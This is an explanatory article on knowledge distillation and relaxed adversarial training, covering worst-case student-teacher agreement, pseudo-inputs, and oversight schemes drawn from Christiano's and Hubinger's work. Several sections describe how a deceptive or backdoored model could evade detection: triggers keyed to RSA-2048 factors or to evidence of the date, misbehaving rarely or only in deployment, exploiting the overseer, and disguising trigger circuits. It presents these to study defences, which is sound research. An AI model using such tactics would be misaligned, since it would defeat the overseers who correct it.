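# Adversarial training and relaxed adversaries for making a student model match its teacher in the worst case

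## Students, teachers and agreement in the worst case

Distillation is a machine learning method for copying the behaviour of a slow or expensive system, the teacher, into a faster model, the student. Engineers run the teacher on many inputs, record its outputs, and adjust the student until its outputs are close to the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 2006 proposal for compressing large models, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name.

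The teacher is often a large neural network, but it can also be a search procedure or people working with tools. The explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its teacher is a tree search that explores many continuations before choosing a move, and its student is a network that learns to predict the outcome of the search without running it.

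A student can match its teacher closely on average and still depart from it on rare inputs. If people have good reason to trust the teacher but the student answers the public, their trust is misplaced on those inputs. The usual proposal is adversarial training, in which an adversary (a person, an algorithm or another model) searches for inputs on which the student fails, and the student then trains on those inputs. Some versions relax the search by letting the adversary describe a class of situations (a "pseudo-input") or alter the student's internal states directly.

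### What distillation minimises

A classifier or a language model produces a probability for every possible answer. It first computes a score $z_i$ for each answer $i$, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Hinton and colleagues train the student on the teacher's whole distribution because even its tiny probabilities carry information. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Raising the temperature during training makes such small probabilities large enough to influence the student. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a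 larger network, which made 67.

The standard measure of the gap between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Distillation in its common form, which Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, set out for output-matching methods, lowers the average of this quantity:

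$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The teacher's distribution over outputs is $p_T(\cdot\mid x)$ and the student's is $p_{S,\theta}(\cdot\mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the student's adjustable parameters.

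The order of the two distributions matters. With the teacher first, as above ("forward" KL), the loss penalises a student that gives low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. With the student first ("reverse" KL), it penalises outputs that the student produces but the teacher rarely does. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out that reverse KL also ignores the teacher's other outputs if the student never produces them. Suppose the teacher gives some harmful answer a probability of one in a billion, the student gives it one in a thousand, and the two otherwise agree. Forward KL on that input is then about 0.001 and reverse KL about 0.013, so reverse KL penalises this kind of mismatch more heavily.

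The choice between forward and reverse KL matters more when the student has limited capacity. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a teacher distribution with two peaks and a student too simple to copy it. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student's probability across both peaks and leaves extra probability in the gap between them, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one peak.

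Language models write one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so engineers must also decide whose text supplies the context. In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher grades each token. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) states the reverse-KL version as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

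where $y$ is a text that the student wrote in reply to $x$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. Who writes and which way round the divergence runs are separate choices, although, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) observes, people often run them together. The method is attractive on cost: according to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of its own training runs, it equalled reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks for a fraction of the price.

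The on-policy distillation objective is still an average, now taken over the student's own typical texts. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that in successful runs, the student and teacher increasingly agree on high-probability tokens in contexts the student visits. The student gets little correction in contexts it seldom reaches.

### From the average to the maximum

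Suppose a student disagrees badly with its teacher on one input in a million. A test of 10,000 questions has about a 99 percent chance of containing no such input, in which case the student gets a perfect score. Over ten million uses, we would still expect ten bad disagreements if users' questions resemble the test questions. The number could be much higher if users' questions drift towards the bad inputs or somebody searches for such inputs on purpose.

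Rare disagreements between student and teacher affect the training loss almost as little as they affect the test. For example, on a rare input with two possible answers, the teacher might give the safe one with probability 0.999 and the student with probability 0.001. The divergence there is about 6.9, which is huge for a single input, but if the input occurs one time in a million, it adds only 0.0000069 to the average. If the student is also off by one percentage point on every ordinary input, giving an answer 79 percent of the time where the teacher gives it 80 percent, that adds about 0.0003. Correcting this small error therefore lowers the loss more than forty times as much as correcting the reversal on the rare input.

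An experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows the same masking at a larger scale. They removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student then made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, or about 2 percent, but 133 of them were on the 1,010 threes, a rate of 13 percent. (These are errors against the true digit, but the teacher was right so often that counting disagreements with it would make little difference.) Most of the errors on threes occurred because the student's bias for the digit 3 was too low, and once the researchers corrected it, the student got only 14 threes wrong. The student had therefore learned a good deal about threes from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, but the researchers could correct the bias because they knew which digit was missing.

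A worst-case objective replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{x\in X}\;d\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{S,\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$X$ is a stated set of inputs and $d$ is any measure of disagreement, such as KL divergence, or a function that is 1 when the two systems give different answers and 0 when they give the same one. The student's parameters $\theta$ minimise the largest disagreement on any input in $X$. This objective no longer depends on the distribution $D$, so rare inputs count as much as common ones. If the maximum is below a chosen tolerance, student and teacher agree in the worst case on $X$, so the value of this guarantee depends heavily on which inputs $X$ contains.

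The best-known objective of this kind comes from image recognition and stops halfway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $y$ is now the correct label of image $x$, $\delta$ is a small change to the image, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $L$ is the loss. The maximum covers only the neighbourhood of each image, and the average over images remains. If the loss is close to zero, no permitted change fools the network. Changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ are another matter.

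### Full and one-sided agreement

Full agreement requires the student to stay within tolerance of the teacher on every input in $X$, which is difficult. Hinton and colleagues remark that a small model typically cannot match its teacher's probabilities exactly. Go illustrates a possible reason, since a student that agreed with the tree search on every legal position would have to do in one pass what the search does in many.

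A weaker demand is one-sided. The student may be worse than the teacher, but it must never be unacceptable where the teacher is acceptable. Write $A(x,y)=1$ if output $y$ is acceptable on input $x$, and let $y_T$ and $y_S$ be the outputs of teacher and student. The requirement is then

$$A(x,y_T)=1\;\Rightarrow\;A(x,y_S)=1\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) adopts two conditions for a useful notion of acceptability from the researcher Paul Christiano. People should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. On this view, honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. For example, if a teacher answers a medical question correctly, the student may reply that it does not know, but it must not recommend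 a lethal dose.

Far more students can meet this requirement, because it demands no special skill on strange inputs. They only need a safe way to be unhelpful there, and the average loss can still train them to be useful elsewhere. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a study from Redwood Research, separates these two goals in its problem statement. One function scores ordinary performance and is averaged, while a separate yes-or-no test identifies catastrophes. The search for rare failures can concentrate on that simpler test.

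The assumption that acceptable behaviour is easy to achieve may not always hold, however. A system controlling a car at speed cannot stay safe by doing nothing, and recognising a lethal dose takes some of the same knowledge as prescribing a correct one. The definition of acceptability also has to make the judge assess the system's decision, not just the outcome. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, but a reader's comment beneath the essay objects that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, since an environment could cause a disaster regardless of what the system did.

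Failures can also be divided into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the student behaves erratically because it does not know how to handle an unfamiliar situation. In a malign failure, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger describes how this could happen if a model's ability to plan carries over to new situations but the goal it acquired in training does not. One-sided agreement allows most benign failures but rules out malign failures and catastrophic mistakes.

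Ziegler and colleagues expect accidents to become rarer as systems improve and deliberate misbehaviour to become the greater worry. They also caution against trusting low failure rates when misbehaviour is deliberate, because a system could misbehave just rarely enough to escape notice in training, or wait until its inputs made clear that it was in real use.

The two kinds of failure are not always distinct, because a small mistake can lead a system to competently pursue the wrong thing. If a model predicts somebody's preferences slightly wrongly, and a planner then searches for the strategy that scores best on the prediction, the planner will tend to find strategies that exploit the error.

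### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training alternates between searching for inputs where the student disagrees with its teacher and updating the student to match the teacher on those inputs.

1. Train the student on the teacher's outputs over ordinary inputs.
2. Let the adversary search $X$ for an input on which the student is likely to fail.
3. Run teacher and student on that input and measure their disagreement or, for one-sided agreement, have a judge decide whether the student's output is unacceptable.
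4. If the student has failed, add the input to the training data with the teacher's output as the target, and update the student.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

Christiano's essay begins with an ideal version in which the search covers every possible environment. This version provably converges if the learner is competent, because the number of corrections cannot much exceed the number the learner needs to learn to avoid catastrophes. But an exhaustive search is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Christiano therefore replaces it with a game in which a second model plays the environment and earns a reward whenever it produces a catastrophe. The system moves on to a real task only after the adversary has lost all $N$ games. Christiano acknowledges that this approach has serious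 problems and probably cannot work on its own.

The stopping rule in step 5 is the weak point because it depends on what one adversary finds, while the objective covers all of $X$. If the $N$th distinct failure appears after $2^N$ seconds of searching, a day of search finds 16 failures and a year finds 24, but a million users would together encounter about 44 in that year.

Mądry and colleagues give the best reason for optimism about the inner search, at least for images. Their adversary starts from a random point near the original image and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss, returning to the permitted neighbourhood whenever it steps outside. They restarted this search 100,000 times for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that one run does about as well as many, though they acknowledge that isolated points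 with much higher loss might still exist. They also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist these attacks than to classify ordinary images. The search does not carry over directly to text, because tokens are discrete and an adversary cannot change them gradually.

### What a teacher adds and what it costs

In the image setting, the training target relies on the assumption that a small change to an image does not change its correct label. The adversary must therefore stay close to labelled images. A teacher removes this restriction because it can supply a target for any input the adversary invents.

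Checking the adversary's candidates with the teacher can be slow. If the teacher needs one minute per answer and the adversary tries a million candidates, checking them all would occupy one copy of the teacher for almost two years. Designers can't assume the check is fast, because, as Ziegler and colleagues note, a fast enough check could instead screen every output in deployment. A natural way to save time is to train a fast model to stand in for the slow part of the teacher. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) does this with a model that predicts what the expert would do. But the stand-in is itself a student with rare errors, and an adversary that searches against it may find those errors instead of the original student's.

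The teacher may also be unreliable on the inputs an adversary favours. If it is a neural network, strange inputs can fool it too, and training on its answers to them teaches the student the same mistakes. Christiano's essay limits this problem by counting a failure only when the system could plausibly have faced the situation. It also requires the judge to be more competent than the system in training, since a person might not recognise that a powerful system's action is catastrophic.

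Amplification is a way to build a teacher stronger than the current student. An expert breaks a question into parts, passes them to several copies of the student and combines their answers. The student then learns to predict the answers this combined system would give, and the expert uses copies of the improved student to form the next, stronger teacher.

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert, and their models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They did not test whether people can break up messy real problems in this way. Repeating the cycle also makes it more important that each distillation is accurate, because any undetected departure from the teacher in one round becomes part of the teacher in the next.

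## The proposals: searching for bad inputs and for descriptions of them

Amplification works only if each student stays faithful to its teacher on rare inputs as well as common ones. In February 2018 Christiano surveyed the techniques that might achieve this, writing as an outsider to all of them and claiming no new ideas. Christiano worried that a powerful system could do irreversible damage before anyone could retrain it, so good average performance on the training inputs would not be enough. Christiano considered the difficulty of doing better one of the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible for systems built with current machine learning methods.

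Christiano still had some hope, partly because he mainly wanted to rule out malign failures, in which the student competently does harm, and could accept many ordinary mistakes. He also hoped that amplification would provide an overseer, meaning the teacher in its role as judge, that was smarter than the student. Such an overseer could probably recognise a harmful plan, whereas researchers who despaired of reliability had often pictured a model much smarter than its judge. This would give researchers a definite goal, which is to find a student that never gives an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

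### Search, proof and inspection

Christiano grouped the techniques into adversarial training, verification and transparency. Adversarial training is the most direct, but failures get harder and harder to find. The assumption used earlier, that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, is Christiano's. Under it, a billion seconds of computing (about 32 years) yields about 30 failures, and the next billion yields one more.

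Real failures may not thin out so regularly. But if they thin out at all like this, it makes more sense to look for ways to make the adversary's job easier than to search for longer.

Verification replaces the search with a certificate, a proof that no input makes the system behave badly. Proofs about large networks are hard, and somebody must first write down exactly what "badly" means, which for most of what people care about nobody can do. Christiano's way round this bears directly on distillation. The written definition could be a slow, trusted model of the overseer, because nobody has to run it once the student is in use. A proof that the fast student never does what the slow model would reject would then turn a slow reliable model into a fast reliable one. (Verification is also the mathematical dual of adversarial search, in that a proof has to exclude everything an adversary could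 find.)

Transparency means looking inside the student to learn when it would fail. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only check the answers, they may conclude that humans always do this work faithfully. Looking inside the humans' heads might reveal that they work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently as soon as they had a chance to escape. The aliens would then know which test to run. Similarly, engineers who understand a failure before it happens can construct examples of it and train the student on them.

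### Describing a situation instead of constructing it

An adversary may foresee a situation in which the student would behave badly, yet be unable to construct an input that presents it. Suppose a student would start deceiving its users if it became convinced that the company running it had collapsed. The adversary may suspect this, but it cannot write the months of consistent news reports, emails and bank records that would convince the student. It can still easily describe such an input, for example as one that "contains convincing evidence that the company has collapsed".

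That sentence is a pseudo-input. In a 2019 revision of the earlier argument, Christiano proposed accepting such descriptions from the adversary in place of concrete inputs. When the adversary supplies a concrete input, the student runs on it and the overseer judges the output, but a description gives the overseer no output to judge. The overseer must instead work out what the student would do in a situation of that kind, and training penalises the student according to the overseer's answer.

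*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes Christiano's two requirements for such a scheme. It must remain "easy enough" for the student to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the student fails, if one exists. These requirements conflict because each kind of description the designers permit gives the adversary another way to succeed but also gives the student another demand to satisfy, and some demands are impossible.

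The description "an input that contains X" is fair, because a good student can behave well whatever X is. Hubinger contrasts it with a description of whatever inputs would give the student murderous intentions. This second description is unfair because it includes the bad behaviour, so even a perfectly safe student fails on it. Christiano's version therefore needs a rule that allows the first description and excludes the second, and it is not obvious how to write one.

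### Weighting descriptions by their probability

Hubinger's answer was to drop the rule and weight each description by how likely it is to come true. The starting point is a version close to Christiano's, in which the overseer is an amplified copy of the student, for instance a person who can consult the student many times. One question to this overseer produces the description, and a second asks whether the student would behave unacceptably under it. Hubinger then replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment:

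$$\max_{\alpha}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(M(x)\text{ is unacceptable}\;\big|\;\alpha(x)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the student, $x$ is an input drawn from those it will receive in deployment, and $\alpha$ is a description that is either true or false of any input. The first factor is the probability that the description is true of $x$, and the second is the probability that the student behaves unacceptably on $x$ given that it is. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, the overseer estimates both factors, and the student trains to make this product small.

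Suppose the adversary suspects that a student gives dangerous advice whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The overseer estimates that one message in 10,000 will contain the phrase, and that the student would fail on 90 percent of those. The penalty is $0.0001\times 0.9=0.00009$, or 90 expected failures in a million messages. The unfair description from the previous section no longer penalizes a safe student, because it holds with probability zero and so the product is zero.

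The product of the two factors is the probability that the description holds and the student fails, so it can never exceed the student's true probability of failure. The table continues the example, assuming that the student fails on 12 of every 100,000 messages, nine because of the phrase and three for other reasons.

| Description | Probability that it holds | Probability of failure if it holds | Product |
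|---|---|---|---|
| Any message at all | 1 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| Messages containing the phrase | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Messages containing the phrase, sent on a Tuesday | 0.000014 | 0.9 | 0.000013 |
| Messages on which the student fails | 0.00012 | 1 | 0.00012 |

The adversary can attain the maximum with the description "any message at all", which is always true and takes no cleverness to find. Hubinger stated in a footnote that the formula is exact only if some description picks out all the failing inputs and no others. A reader corrected this condition in a comment on the post, noting that the description only has to include every failing input and may also include any number of harmless ones.

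If a description that contains no information already gives the right answer, searching for better ones cannot raise the maximum, so a good description helps only by making the second factor easier to estimate. The overseer has little chance of judging directly that a student fails on 0.012 percent of all messages, but a much better chance of judging what the student does with one particular phrase, especially if it can see how the student processes that phrase. The last row of the table has the opposite problem, because its second factor is trivial and all the difficulty is in the first.

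Christiano had called building a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle. Hubinger acknowledges that the new penalty does not remove this difficulty. Much of it shifts to estimating the probabilities. The estimates can also miss most of the risk when failures are spread across many unrelated triggers. If a student has 1,000 such triggers, each causing one failure in ten million messages, a description of any single trigger accounts for only a thousandth of the failures.

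Weighting by probability also gives up part of the original aim. A worst-case objective counts a rare input as heavily as a common one, but a penalty weighted by a situation's probability is again an average over deployment, although it uses far better information than the training loss does. This matters most when somebody is looking for the trigger. A phrase that ordinary users would type once in a billion messages adds almost nothing to the student's penalty, but a hostile user who discovers it can type it repeatedly. The overseer's forecast of deployment would have to account for that user.

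### Triggers that the adversary cannot produce

Christiano's 2019 revision uses a deliberately silly example to show why descriptions of bad inputs are needed. A model picks a cryptographic puzzle and behaves badly only if its input contains the solution. The puzzle is to factor RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. The model can quickly check a proposed solution by multiplying two numbers, but finding the factors is much harder. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly therefore cannot write an input that makes it misbehave. The model will still misbehave in use if somebody publishes the factors and they appear in its input.

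Nobody had published the factors of RSA-2048 by 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors factoring records. The largest number factored from the RSA challenge was RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Factoring it took the equivalent of about 30 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over up to 2,048 processors. By the site's extrapolation, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor with the same method and would take roughly a trillion processor-years.

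In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had led their researchers to mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. Two days earlier, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break RSA-2048. There, "RSA-2048" means the encryption standard, which uses numbers of the same size as the challenge number. So the example still works, but the mathematical problem it depends on could become easier without much warning.

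Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the smaller number with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026, and prints both primes. Suppose a model trained in 2019 had used RSA-896 as the puzzle for its trigger. Testers at the time would have had little hope of setting off the trigger. Today anybody could do so by pasting two 135-digit numbers from a web page. Testers could do the same, but only if they knew which puzzle the model used, and by then the model might have been in use for seven years.

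With a pseudo-input, the adversary can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without having the factors. The overseer then estimates how likely such an input is and what the model would do with it. Because the overseer cannot sample these inputs, it has to base the second estimate on knowledge of the model. Hubinger gives two reasons why this might be feasible. First, a description cannot affect the model's behaviour if the model has no way of testing whether it holds, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions that the model can test. Second, the overseer is built from the model, so it should have information about those conditions too.

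Assigning probabilities to mathematical facts is difficult because ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of one, even if nobody has found the proof. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer, without first producing an example, how much it would pay for a contract. The contract pays one dollar if the description holds and the model behaves unacceptably, and it refunds the buyer in full if the description turns out false. If the overseer would pay at most 90 cents, its estimate for the second factor is 0.9.

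Some triggers are harder to handle than RSA-2048. That number is known to have factors because it is known not to be prime, but a trigger could instead require a solution that may not exist. One reader proposed a text whose SHA-512 hash, a fingerprint of 512 binary digits, is all zeros. Mathematicians strongly suspect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it. An adversary that had to show that its description can be satisfied would miss this trigger, but without that requirement it could report failures that can never happen. Hubinger's weighting reduces this problem because doubt about whether a solution exists lowers its first factor.

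Dates are a more ordinary example. A language model trained on web text can often estimate when a document was written, and all its inputs in deployment come from after its training. A model that misbehaves whenever the input gives a date after 2027 is easy to catch, because the adversary can type a false date. It is much harder to catch a model that misbehaves only when the input contains convincing evidence of the date, such as detailed news of events that its testers could not have predicted. Again, the adversary would have to invent evidence that the model only has to recognise.

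Another reader of Hubinger's post made a general objection of this kind. Checking a solution is usually much easier than proposing one, and in the relaxed scheme the adversary must still propose descriptions, while the student only has to check its inputs. The student might not contain any information in advance about which inputs would trigger its bad behavior. Building the adversary from the student would then help little, since there would be no stored plan for the adversary to use.

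### Failures without a recognisable trigger

A student might also misbehave at random, for example once in every million answers whatever the input. No description of the inputs can single out these failures, so one that is always true works as well as any other. Its second factor is one in a million, far too small to estimate from a few trials. If training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, a long record without failures gives some assurance, quantified in the next section. A deceptive model could also misbehave at random on purpose. Hubinger adds that such a model might misbehave mainly where it matters most, in which case even a low failure rate would not be reassuring.

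Other models may be harmless throughout training and become dangerous later. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that behaves well only because it has not thought far enough to conclude that deception would serve its goals. It would reach that conclusion with more time or more information about its own situation. An overseer examining the model would find no deceptive plan, because none exists yet. To catch the problem, the overseer would have to predict how the model's reasoning would develop in every situation it might encounter. Other AI systems could also be searching for situations that would make the model deceptive.

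A student that has learned to predict which outputs the overseer will accept might use that ability to behave acceptably or to find harmful outputs that the overseer would miss. The overseer may not be able to tell which from the outputs alone, since it approves of the outputs it sees in both cases. Hubinger suggests that a record of how the student developed during training could help the overseer tell the difference.

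### An overseer built from the model it oversees

In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the student itself. It proposes the descriptions, estimates both probabilities and judges what is acceptable. This keeps the overseer ahead of the student as the student improves, but a corrupted student could corrupt the checks on itself. Hubinger separates two problems. The recursion problem is how to stop the overseer from behaving unacceptably when the student inside it does. The oversight problem is how to ensure that even an honest overseer can detect and correct a bad student.

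The proposed remedy for the recursion problem is to keep people involved, especially early on, and to have an older, trusted version of the student examine the newer one. Suppose a trustworthy student would need at least 1,000 training steps before it could deceive its overseer. Within every 1,000 steps, the last version to pass inspection examines the current one. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it repeatedly halves the interval to find the step where the behaviour began, which takes about ten checks. Training then restarts from just before that step, with a correction. The scheme only has to handle students that training could reach from a good starting point.

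However, the halving works only if bad behaviour persists once it appears. The interval of 1,000 steps is also an assumption that needs justification, because a student that changed suddenly, perhaps after acquiring a new ability, might go from honest to deceptive between two inspections.

The oversight problem breaks down into four conditions, which Hubinger states roughly as follows.

1. If the overseer believes that the probability of unacceptable behaviour is below some small threshold, it really is below the threshold.
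2. If the probability is above the threshold, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without great difficulty.
4. Training can find, also without great difficulty, a student that the overseer confidently and correctly judges to be safe.

The first condition requires good calibration about very small numbers. The overseer needs a fair idea of what deployment will look like, and this knowledge is a hazard because a deceptive student could use it to tell deployment from training. The second and third conditions are easier to meet than they look if the overseer is suspicious by default. The adversary then only has to name a plausible failure that nobody has been able to rule out, rather than prove that the student is bad, and there are many such failures when the student is opaque.

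If the overseer penalizes every student whose workings it cannot understand, a safe but opaque student receives the same penalty as a dangerous one, so training does not favor the safe one. The fourth condition therefore requires a student that is demonstrably safe and performs about as well as students trained without these constraints. Hubinger considers this the most critical of the four conditions. Nobody has shown that such students exist for demanding tasks.

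Another difficulty, unrelated to deception, is that a learned overseer is vulnerable to adversarial attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by researchers at FAR.AI, points out that all contemporary machine learning systems have this weakness, including superhuman game-playing programs. A student trained to lower the overseer's penalty might therefore learn to exploit the overseer's errors and remain as dangerous as before. An adversary trained to raise the penalty might learn to offer descriptions that draw a high penalty for no good reason.

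Instead of using a separate adversary, the overseer could estimate the student's overall chance of failure, which amounts to using the always-true description every time. Hubinger gives two reasons for keeping the adversary. The designers can require its output to take a form that the overseer can easily check, and the adversary can improve by training on its own record of success. The adversary could also be a separate system, such as a theorem prover that searches for the weakest assumptions under which the student provably misbehaves. A system that only ever sees theorems would have less opportunity to learn deception, though somebody would still have to show that it was safe.

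### Looking for the trigger inside the student

The best reply to the RSA-2048 example is that the trigger has to be somewhere inside the model. Christiano argues this for malign failures in general. A student must use its intelligence to do harm competently, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of the student that do something useful on the training inputs. A part that rarely or never ran during training would not have learned to do anything clever. A malign failure must therefore use parts that are active during training, where conditions happen to keep them harmless, so in some sense the student must be testing for those conditions all along.

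If so, the overseer can look for the test instead of guessing the input. In the RSA-2048 example, the model has to check every input for the two factors, so a sufficiently good inspection would find this check even when the input is ordinary text. The inspection might also show what the model does when the check succeeds. Benign failures can't be detected in the same way, because a student that merely handles a strange input badly need not have contained anything specific to that input beforehand.

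Hubinger therefore sees transparency as the central problem of the approach. The overseer would need to know which conditions the student's decisions depend on, what the student would do in situations that nobody can construct, and, if the student searches for good plans, what criterion it uses to rank them. Tools that inspect a finished network might provide some of this information. Engineers could also reward the student for being easy to inspect, or design it from the start with its knowledge of the world and its objective in separate parts. With that design, the overseer could concentrate on the objective after checking that the other parts were neutral.

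A more drastic version removes the objective and keeps only a model that predicts the world, which people would consult when making their own decisions. Hubinger is unsure whether this could compete with systems that act for themselves.

A reader of the RSA-2048 example suggested that if the model contains a mechanism for "misbehave if the number has been factored", an adversary with access to the model's internals could change it to "misbehave" without needing the factors. The experiments that perturb a student's activations use the same idea. The reader also warned that this could cause false alarms, because a good model may contain a mechanism for predicting what a hostile opponent would do, and a small change might turn the prediction into an action.

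Another reply was that the model could disguise the mechanism. Deciding whether two circuits compute the same function takes a great deal of computation in general, so a trigger could be spread across the network in a form that no inspection would recognise and no small change would activate. It is less clear that ordinary training would produce such a trigger. Christiano's argument about intelligence suggests that the model would use the harmful mechanism regularly, which would probably make it easier to find than a deliberately scrambled circuit. The mechanism would be harder to find in a model that was actively trying to escape detection.

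Christiano also warned about using transparency to drive training. Each time engineers find a failure and train it away, they select for students in which they find no failures, and some of those students will have failures that the tools cannot detect. After many rounds, only the incomprehensible failures may remain. Christiano thought that unless the engineers had great confidence in their methods, they should treat one glimpse of a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rethink the project. This is hard to reconcile with a training loop designed to find and correct such failures.

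### Reaching full coverage and knowing it

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that better worst-case behaviour was worth pursuing but doubted that these techniques could guarantee it. To succeed, adversarial training must find every way the student could fail catastrophically, because any failure it misses might occur in deployment. Shah granted that an adversary with enough extra information about the student might do this, but thought it would be very hard to get a strong argument that no failures remained. When an adversary finds no failures, that result alone doesn't show whether the student is safe or the search was inadequate.

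Shah raised a similar doubt about transparency, since nobody can show that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form people can understand. He also read Christiano as assuming that a student cannot behave intelligently outside its training inputs. Christiano replied that his claim was narrower. The parts of a student that show intelligence must have done something on the training inputs, because they became intelligent only by doing well on those inputs, but they may still work perfectly well on other inputs. Shah accepted the clarification. Christiano's claim supports the view that a trigger leaves traces inside the student, but it does not provide a way to recognise them all.

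Shah and Christiano also disagreed about how much computation verification would take. If a slow model of the overseer defines acceptable behaviour, Shah expected that a proof would need to consult that model many more times than training does, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and that the ratio would get worse as the environment became more complex. Christiano answered that the slow model need only use somewhat more computation than the student, and that the ratio might depend on what one wants to prove. If nearly every student already has some acceptable student close to it, and the task uses almost all of the student's capacity, then checking acceptability might add little to the computation needed to learn the task.

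That answer assumes that acceptable behaviour is easy, which is doubtful for systems such as the speeding car. Even if the assumption holds, the answer addresses only the overhead of a guarantee and not Shah's main point, because a student can be easy to make safe but hard to prove safe. Christiano did not claim otherwise. In 2018 he thought that all of the approaches looked very difficult, that nobody had found a convincing reason why they must fail, and that they might succeed together even if each would fail alone.

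## What a finite number of questions to the teacher can prove

Random testing is a weak way to search for failures, but anybody can calculate its strength. Engineers draw inputs from the distribution the student will face, run the student and teacher on each one, and count the disagreements.

### Clean records

Suppose the student disagrees with its teacher on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent tests show no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

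$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ clean tests, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$, since a higher rate would give a clean record less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers use the same calculation. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form for small trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory requirements call for the approximation when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

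With 10,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below one in 3,300, which still allows 300 disagreements in a million uses. Unless researchers find a way to estimate failures too rare to sample, lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests, or almost six years of work for a teacher that needs a minute per answer. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the 10,000 tests were about drug doses, the student could still disagree with the teacher on 3 percent of dose questions.

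The rate matters less to most people than whether anything will go wrong in use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calculates this for a student that has behaved acceptably for $n$ steps and will run for $m$ more. Let $q$ be the unknown chance of acceptable behaviour at each step, and suppose that before any evidence every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $n$ clean steps, Bayes' rule gives $q$ the density $(n+1)q^n$, so the chance that the next $m$ steps are clean too is

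$$\int_0^1 (n+1)\,q^n\,q^m\,dq=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

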